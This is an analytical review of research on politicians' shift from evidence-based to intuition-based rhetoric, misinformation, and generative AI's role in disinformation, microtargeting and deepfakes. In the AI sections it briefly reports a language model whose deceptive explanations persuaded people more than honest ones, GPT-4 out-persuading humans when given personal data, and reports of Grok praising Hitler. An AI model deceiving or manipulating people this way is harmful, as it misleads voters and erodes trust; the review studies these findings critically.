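*German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) scored 4.5 million tweets by more than 2,000 German politicians and 59,170 speeches in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Between 2015–2019 and 2020–2025, average EMI fell from 0.027 to −0.035 on Twitter and from 0.205 to −0.147 in parliament.

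The researchers measured the size of these changes with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. It was −0.083 for tweets and −0.281 for speeches. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random later tweet would score lower than a random earlier one about 52% of the time, barely more than chance. For speeches the figure would be about 58%. With millions of tweets, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

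The far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) entered the Bundestag in 2017. Its speeches averaged −0.47, while those of the longer-established parties ranged from −0.11 to 0.11, so its arrival alone would have lowered the overall average. But scores also dropped among the other parties at that election, and the drop remained after the researchers allowed for changes in topic. This suggests that the other parties began to speak differently. They may have been copying a style that seemed to win votes, or arguing more fiercely with a party they despised.

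It is less clear that the AfD was responsible. Scores dropped again at the elections of 2021 and 2025, when the party was already in parliament. The estimated drop in 2025 (0.49) was larger than in 2017 (0.43), although it rests on few speeches. Saleth and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the shifts to the AfD's entry alone. They mention the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as other possible influences, but both came too late to explain the 2017 drop. The German score is also a rougher measure than the American one. Its AUC was 0.72, and individual raters agreed only weakly about which passages were based on evidence.

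### Does the style spread?

In *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* (2025), Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues examined 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets by members of Congress. They used the older honesty lists and subtracted belief-speaking scores from fact-speaking scores. Tweets that leaned towards fact-speaking tended to get replies that did too, and the same was true of belief-speaking.

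People who like evidence might follow politicians who cite it. To check this, the researchers looked at 2,105 people who had replied to both kinds of tweet from the same politician. These people adapted their style to the tweet they were answering, with a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 394 Americans. They had Claude, an AI model, write tweets for and against a position on each of ten political topics, in both styles. Each participant replied to one randomly chosen tweet per topic. The same people wrote in a more fact-speaking style when they answered fact-speaking tweets. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, which is larger than on Twitter, but this is partly to be expected because the researchers had picked the tweets with the most extreme scores.

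The experiment randomly assigned the tweet each person saw, so it shows that the style of a message affects the style of the reply. This is the best causal evidence in this line of research, but it doesn't show that people came to care more about evidence, because someone answering a tweet about a study will naturally mention the study. The experiment also did not test whether the effect lasts beyond the reply or changes people's beliefs or votes.

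The experiment also failed to confirm a more worrying result from Twitter, where belief-speaking tweets drew slightly more hostile partisan language in reply. The style of the tweet had no significant effect on hostility, and the estimate pointed slightly in the opposite direction. Hostile language in the tweet itself did have an effect. Carrella and colleagues say plainly that the Twitter finding did not replicate. Lewandowsky and Garcia's later review cites it as evidence that the drift and polarisation are linked from moment to moment, without mentioning the failed replication.

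### Does the drift do harm?

Aroyehun and colleagues compared EMI in Congress with polarisation, lawmaking and inequality. Polarisation, measured by how differently the two parties vote, was higher when EMI was lower (a correlation of −0.62). It also predicted lower EMI one session later, but EMI did not predict later polarisation. In the preprint, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) called polarisation "an immediate driver of politicians' rhetoric", but in the published version they wrote only that the two "evolve in tandem". Neither wording supports the idea that intuition-based speech polarised Congress, and the data fit the reverse somewhat better. Part of the correlation may also come from the word list, because members of a polarised Congress probably accuse one another of lying more often.

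Congress passed more important legislation in sessions with higher EMI, even after the researchers allowed for polarisation and the public's appetite for regulation. But this analysis covers just 27 sessions and ends in 2004, so it misses much of the decline. It also compares speeches and laws from the same session, so it can't show which came first. Work on a major bill could itself raise EMI, because it gives members more reason to talk about studies, programmes and procedures.

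The 1933–35 session of Congress is a counterexample. It had one of the lowest EMI scores before the 1970s, yet it passed the first New Deal laws, which were among the most consequential in American history. Aroyehun and colleagues attribute the low score to the Depression, and they may be right, but the case shows that a legislature can have a low score and still get a great deal done.

The link with inequality looks the most impressive. The correlation between EMI and the share of income going to the top 1% in the next session is −0.95, and the relationship is strongest when EMI is measured two sessions before inequality. Lewandowsky and Garcia suggest that evidence-based debate leads to more legislation, which takes a few years to reduce inequality.

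But two slow trends that turn at about the same time will be strongly correlated whether or not one causes the other. EMI rose from the 1940s to the 1970s and then fell, while inequality did roughly the opposite. The data therefore contain one big turning point, and anything else that turned in the 1970s could explain it about as well. Lewandowsky and Garcia point out that Americans' trust in one another and confidence in institutions also turned in those years. The researchers found that EMI helps to predict inequality even after accounting for the previous session's inequality and polarisation. This makes coincidence less likely, but with 38 sessions it cannot exclude a common cause. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, since a productive Congress can pass laws that increase inequality.

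The international study has the advantage of covering several countries with different histories. Aroyehun and colleagues compared EMI with an index of deliberative democracy from V-Dem, a project that collects experts' ratings of political systems. Within each country, years with higher EMI tended to have higher ratings, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.59. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for stable differences between countries and for changes common to all of them in a given year.

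Some of this agreement arises because V-Dem's experts rate, among other things, whether politicians give reasons for their positions and respect counterarguments. A parliament whose members stop giving reasons would therefore tend to score lower on both measures. The correlation may partly show that two measures of political debate agree, which supports the EMI score but is not evidence that rhetoric damages democracy.

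The timing does not show whether one influenced the other, either. EMI in one year predicted the democracy rating in the next, but the rating also predicted later EMI. Unlike the congressional analysis, these models did not control for the previous value of the measure they predicted. Both measures change slowly, so last year's EMI is close to this year's and would predict this year's rating even if neither influenced the other.

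Higher EMI was also associated with clearer laws and more predictable enforcement, after the researchers controlled for judicial independence, political patronage, national income and the democracy rating. The two measures overlap less here. But adding EMI to the model raised the share of variation it explained only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.9%.

Aroyehun and colleagues acknowledge an "absence of causal evidence" in the congressional study. Lewandowsky and Garcia write that the direction of causality "must be considered unresolved for all of those outcomes".

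The experiments by Huttunen and Lewandowsky come closer to showing harm. In them, people who judged honesty by sincerity tolerated more violations of democratic norms. Asking people to judge by accuracy instead lowered their tolerance by 0.35 points on the political right and 0.63 points on the left, on a seven-point scale. But the experiments changed the standard that participants applied, not the speeches they heard. Connecting them to the drift in Congress would require showing that years of hearing intuition-based speech change the standard by which voters judge honesty, which none of these studies tests.

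### Is misinformation a cause or a symptom?

Researchers similarly disagree about how much false claims matter. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, 2025) argues that misinformation is common enough to matter and affects both beliefs and behaviour. The paper rebuts what it calls a "minimizing position", the view that misinformation is too rare to be a serious problem and has no causal influence on important political outcomes or behaviour.

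Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation should not be ignored, but they think it mostly reveals deeper problems. They accept that it shapes particular false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause autism, but deny this shows that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, mistrust and polarisation lead people both to accept the false claim and to refuse the vaccine. A parent who already distrusts doctors may refuse the vaccine first, then use the autism claim to justify the decision. The philosopher Daniel Williams, in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, also takes this view and warns that debunking and censorship will not be a "magic bullet".

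Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, called the choice between treating misinformation as a symptom and treating it as a cause a "false dichotomy". Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) develop the point in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, a reply to Altay and Mercier. Distrust makes people more receptive to false claims, which can then deepen their distrust. Counting only a claim's direct effect on behaviour misses indirect effects, such as making people less willing to believe the next official warning.

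Tay and colleagues are surely right that influence can run both ways, but to decide what to do we also need to know how strong it is in each direction. If distrust is the stronger influence, correcting false claims will change few people's behaviour. The experiment by Swire and colleagues gives this worry some support, since correcting Trump's claims seems to have had little effect on how his supporters meant to vote.

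Altay and Mercier's concession about beliefs matters more for elections than for vaccines. A false belief about vaccines does harm mainly when people act on it, but a false belief about an election result is itself much of the harm, because the losers have to accept that they lost. Long-standing distrust may explain why so many Republicans were ready to believe the fraud claims in 2020, but it already existed on election day, so it can't by itself explain why their trust in the result fell so sharply within days.

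## What does Lewandowsky say AI does to shared standards of truth?

In two publications, Lewandowsky and his co-authors argue that much disinformation now does its damage without convincing anyone of a particular claim, unlike the fraud claims of 2020, which changed what people believed about a specific event. They think generative AI (programs that produce text, images and video on request) makes this worse. The publications are a review article, *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026), and *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Lewandowsky and Mario Scharfbillig jointly led *Fractured Reality*, whose twelve authors include Sacha Altay, who disagrees with Lewandowsky about whether misinformation is a cause or a symptom.

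Lewandowsky argues that disinformation used to promote particular false claims, but much of it is now meant to leave people confused and distrustful. More people also judge honesty by sincerity, so being proved wrong hurts a politician less. AI adds to these problems by making misleading material cheaper to produce, more personal and more convincing, and it can leave people thinking they know things they don't.

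### From persuasion to confusion

Scharfbillig and colleagues contrast an older kind of disinformation, "systemic lies", with "shock and chaos", which they place around 2016. As in Lewandowsky's 2020 chapter, the example of the older kind is the claims about Iraqi weapons. The governments that made those claims wanted people to believe them. In "shock and chaos", politicians don't much mind whether people believe a given falsehood, because a stream of falsehoods is enough to stop the public from finding common ground.

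Some evidence fits this account. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research showing that a politician could use Twitter to divert the media from topics that might hurt him. They also report that the lifetime of popular topics on Twitter fell by 32% between 2013 and 2016, which makes it easier for one scandal to displace another.

The history is more conjectural. They do not count how often each kind of disinformation occurred, and two of their examples fit badly. They class climate denial as systemic lies, although much of it was meant to create doubt about the science. They put the "stolen election" claim in the newest stage, although Trump and his allies plainly wanted people to believe it, and many did.

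The claim also varies in strength. The version that is easiest to defend comes from Ecker and colleagues, who write that the use of disinformation to create uncertainty "has grown in prominence". Scharfbillig and colleagues write that the goal today is "often" to distract and generate distrust. The Joint Research Centre's 2026 news announcement, also titled *Fractured reality*, omits "often" and states that the goal is "no longer to make citizens believe false claims".

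Corrections still improve people's beliefs, so the idea that they have lost force also needs qualifying. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a large study that compared nine measures against misinformation, including fact-checks and media literacy tips, and found that almost all helped people tell true from false. But few people see corrections. During the 2016 US presidential election 25% visited a fact-checking website, and in 2020 only 13% did. Even when a correction changes a belief, attitudes and behaviour may stay the same. That would make sense if voters cared mainly about sincerity, but ordinary party loyalty would explain it equally well.

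### The fantasy-industrial complex

Scharfbillig and colleagues call the result a "fantasy-industrial complex", a loose system with nobody in charge, in which politicians, platforms, influencers and ordinary users together build fictional versions of reality. Politicians want attention, influencers want followers, and platforms want people to stay longer and see more advertising. Users pass on stories that flatter their side. The system is "industrial" because it is repeatable and makes money.

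A claim that Trump made in July 2026 fits the description. In *The Liar's Dividend*, the journalist Paul Brandus recounts that Trump said newly declassified documents showed intelligence agencies had hidden Chinese interference, and that China had obtained voting data on 220 million Americans. Friendly news outlets reported that he had "uncovered" this, and his followers spread it on social media. The documents were real, but one of them, an intelligence memo from January 2020, described vote-counting systems as difficult to manipulate on a large scale. Anyone can legally buy public voter registration lists, so having them is no sign of hacking. Yet someone who saw only the friendly coverage could conclude that official documents had proved the election was stolen.

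The term describes cases like this well, although this one did not need AI. But the term is hard to test because it covers true, misleading and false content, and everyone from a president to a person sharing a post. That breadth makes it difficult to say what evidence would show that no such system existed.

### What AI adds

AI makes misleading material easier to produce, since a language model can write fluent text in almost any language within seconds. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones. An evaluation of 466,000 AI-generated claims found that accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In a NewsGuard test, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced videos advancing false claims in 16 of 20 trials. The test did not measure how many people see such videos or believe them.

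The most novel part of the argument concerns people whom nobody is targeting. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so its answer can be fluent even if nobody has checked it. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether her senator supported a tax rise and gets a confident, well-written paragraph. She feels she knows the answer and stops looking, whether or not the paragraph is right. Scharfbillig and colleagues call this the illusion of knowledge. They use "epistemia" for the wider condition in which such answers spread through social media and "the AI said it" becomes a way to avoid responsibility.

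This is mostly conjecture so far. Scharfbillig and colleagues point to evidence that people are starting to use words that chatbots favour, but picking up a chatbot's vocabulary is different from being misled about what one knows. They also overstate when they write that language models "do not retrieve facts" and, unlike human experts, never admit ignorance. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, and they sometimes say they don't know. Scharfbillig and colleagues themselves report that two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, checked facts accurately enough to be useful, although professional fact-checkers did better. A proper test would ask people how much they think they have learned from a chatbot, measure what they actually learned, and compare them with people who used an ordinary search engine.

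### Are personalised messages more persuasive?

Lewandowsky has tested the claim about personalisation himself. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked whether political adverts work better when they suit the reader's personality. They looked at one trait, openness to experience, which is high in people who seek novelty and low in people who prefer the familiar. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated how persuasive they found ten real Facebook adverts, on a scale from 1 to 5. A program had already scored how much each advert's wording would appeal to open people. Two further studies, each with about 800 people, used adverts that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten for readers high or low in openness.

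People found an advert more persuasive when its openness score was close to their own. For the real adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 or 0.08. The drop was 0.03 for ChatGPT's adverts and 0.01 for GPT-3's, and the GPT-3 result was not statistically significant. The automated adverts therefore gained less from matching than the human ones, although both models are now very old.

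Simchon and colleagues calculate that a typical improvement in matching would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000, and they point out that elections are often decided by smaller margins. They count someone as persuaded if she rates an advert above the middle of the scale, which she can do without changing her mind about a policy or her vote.

Other researchers have found no clear benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 data about each reader and had it write tailored political messages. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than GPT-4's generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result.

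*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent changed their mind were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller but did not disappear. These studies best support the simpler worry that AI can write persuasive political messages for everyone at almost no cost.

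Carrella and colleagues also tested whether a warning could protect people from adverts targeted at their personality. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, each participant saw five adverts that did not match their personality and ten that did, five of which came with a pop-up warning that the advert might be targeting them. The matching adverts were more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to have very probably detected even a 5% drop in persuasiveness. This need not mean that people were irrational, since a reader may like an advert that suits her whether or not she knows why she is seeing it.

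### Do warnings work on deepfakes?

Warnings work better on deepfakes, which are AI-made videos that seem to show people saying or doing things they never did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The first two, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a video in which a fictional official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes").

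In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for people told beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 for the control group. The warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and a warning again only partly worked. Across the three experiments, roughly half of the people who had been warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

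John Carter does not exist, so there is no fact about his guilt outside the story. Participants may have treated the video as part of the story, much as film viewers accept that a character is a murderer while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out this kind of explanation. Two later experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake witness who accused someone else. The warning again only partly worked, and giving people reasons to doubt the witness did not make it more effective.

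The European Union's AI Act requires those who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content is artificial. These experiments suggest that labels are worth having but won't undo all the harm.

A general warning that deepfakes exist had a more troubling effect. It didn't make people more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt, even when the video was real (from 2.18 to 1.49). This is the best experimental evidence for the claim about distrust, because it shows that thinking about fakes can make people discount genuine footage. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a deepfake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Loud public alarm about deepfakes could also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

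### Has AI changed elections?

Scharfbillig and colleagues find little sign so far that generative AI has decided or transformed any recent election. They cite a study of 50 democracies that held national elections in 2024, which found "incidents" involving generative AI in 80% of them. But the study counted any political use of generative AI as an incident, so even a party's use of it to design a harmless poster could count.

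They also find that misinformation makes up a fairly small part of what people see. Most estimates put it at 1% to 10% of the news and civic content people consume online, and at 10% to 30% for disputed topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. Between 2017 and 2021, untrustworthy websites received less than 1% of visits to news sites in Britain and Germany and about 4% in the United States and France. But on Facebook they attracted 19% of engagement in the United States and 23% in France. The highest estimates come from searches on a single subject. One study of the top 50 TikTok videos about prostate cancer screening found misinformation in all of them, but most people never search for such videos.

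Misinformation is also concentrated among people inclined to want it. On Facebook, the fifth of users with the most conservative news diets accounted for 62% of exposure to fake news sources. This is a strong reason to doubt that cheaply produced AI content will make a big difference. If the people who want such material already have plenty, producing more may not reach anyone new. That fits Altay and Mercier's view that demand for misinformation comes from deeper problems, such as mistrust.

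The most harmful material can be factually accurate. Anti-vaccine posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false accounted for only 0.3% of views of vaccine content on Facebook. Misleading but factually accurate posts reached more than 20% of American users, and researchers estimated that these posts increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as the flagged posts did. A true headline about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated could increase hesitancy even if the vaccine did not contribute to his death.

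The argument from demand is weaker for chatbots. Many people who would never visit a conspiracy website ask chatbots ordinary questions, and they could pick up errors from the answers without looking for them.

But they could also lose false beliefs that way. Ecker and colleagues describe generative AI as both an "amplifier and mitigator" of misinformation, and Scharfbillig and colleagues cite evidence that language models can talk people out of unsupported conspiracy theories. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sincerity has replaced accuracy. If believers had stopped caring about evidence, arguing with a language model should have had little effect on them.

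The same persuasive skill can spread false beliefs or correct them, so a lot depends on who controls the chatbot. Scharfbillig and colleagues worry that platforms have little reason to use chatbots to correct false beliefs when hostile content keeps people engaged. They also note reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, has praised Hitler and questioned the extent of the Holocaust.

### The remedies and the main objection

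Because Scharfbillig and colleagues blame the system more than its users, they think teaching people to spot falsehoods will not be enough. They want platforms to depend less on advertising, which rewards them for holding people's attention. One option is a tax on digital advertising, for which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a rate of 50% on revenues above $500 million. Another is a market in which speakers stake money on the accuracy of what they post and lose it if a panel of citizens finds the claim false.

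They also want users to be able to choose the algorithm that selects the posts they see, including one from another company. Finally, they want Europe to rely less on foreign technology. They suggest that public bodies buy European systems, and that the EU support decentralised social networks and open European language models.

There is good evidence that changing an algorithm can help. In a field experiment on X, researchers moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility lower in people's feeds. Participants' dislike of the other side fell by about as much as such dislike had risen over three years in the United States. Whether users would choose such a feed is less clear. Data from about 208 million Facebook users suggest that the algorithm accounts for only a third of ideological segregation in news, and that people's own choices account for the rest. With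 more control, some users might separate themselves further.

These remedies are also aimed more at social media than at AI. A chatbot can create an illusion of knowledge just as easily if it is European or is funded by subscriptions instead of advertising.

The main objection is that some of the remedies would give public authorities more influence over what people say and see. A tax on all digital advertising would leave content alone, but Scharfbillig and colleagues also suggest taxing platforms according to how much disinformation or other harmful content appears in samples of their posts, and having citizens' assemblies rate the credibility of websites. Somebody would have to define "harmful", and platforms would have a financial reason to remove anything doubtful. They already remove too much. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, they have reversed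 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems.

Scharfbillig and colleagues reply that moderation need not affect many people, because a small minority of users spreads most misinformation. They add that surveys show majority support for moderation. This is only a partial answer, since free speech is supposed to protect unpopular minorities too.

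*(Why) is misinformation a problem* (2023) raises the question of whether efforts to reduce misinformation are proportionate to the actual problem or only to its perceived scale. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that waiting for conclusive evidence may be too risky. They favour a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which governments begin testing remedies before researchers have firmly established the harm. That standard is reasonable for an easily reversed trial, such as one that lets users choose their own algorithm, but much harder to justify for a tax on whatever officials judge to be harmful speech.
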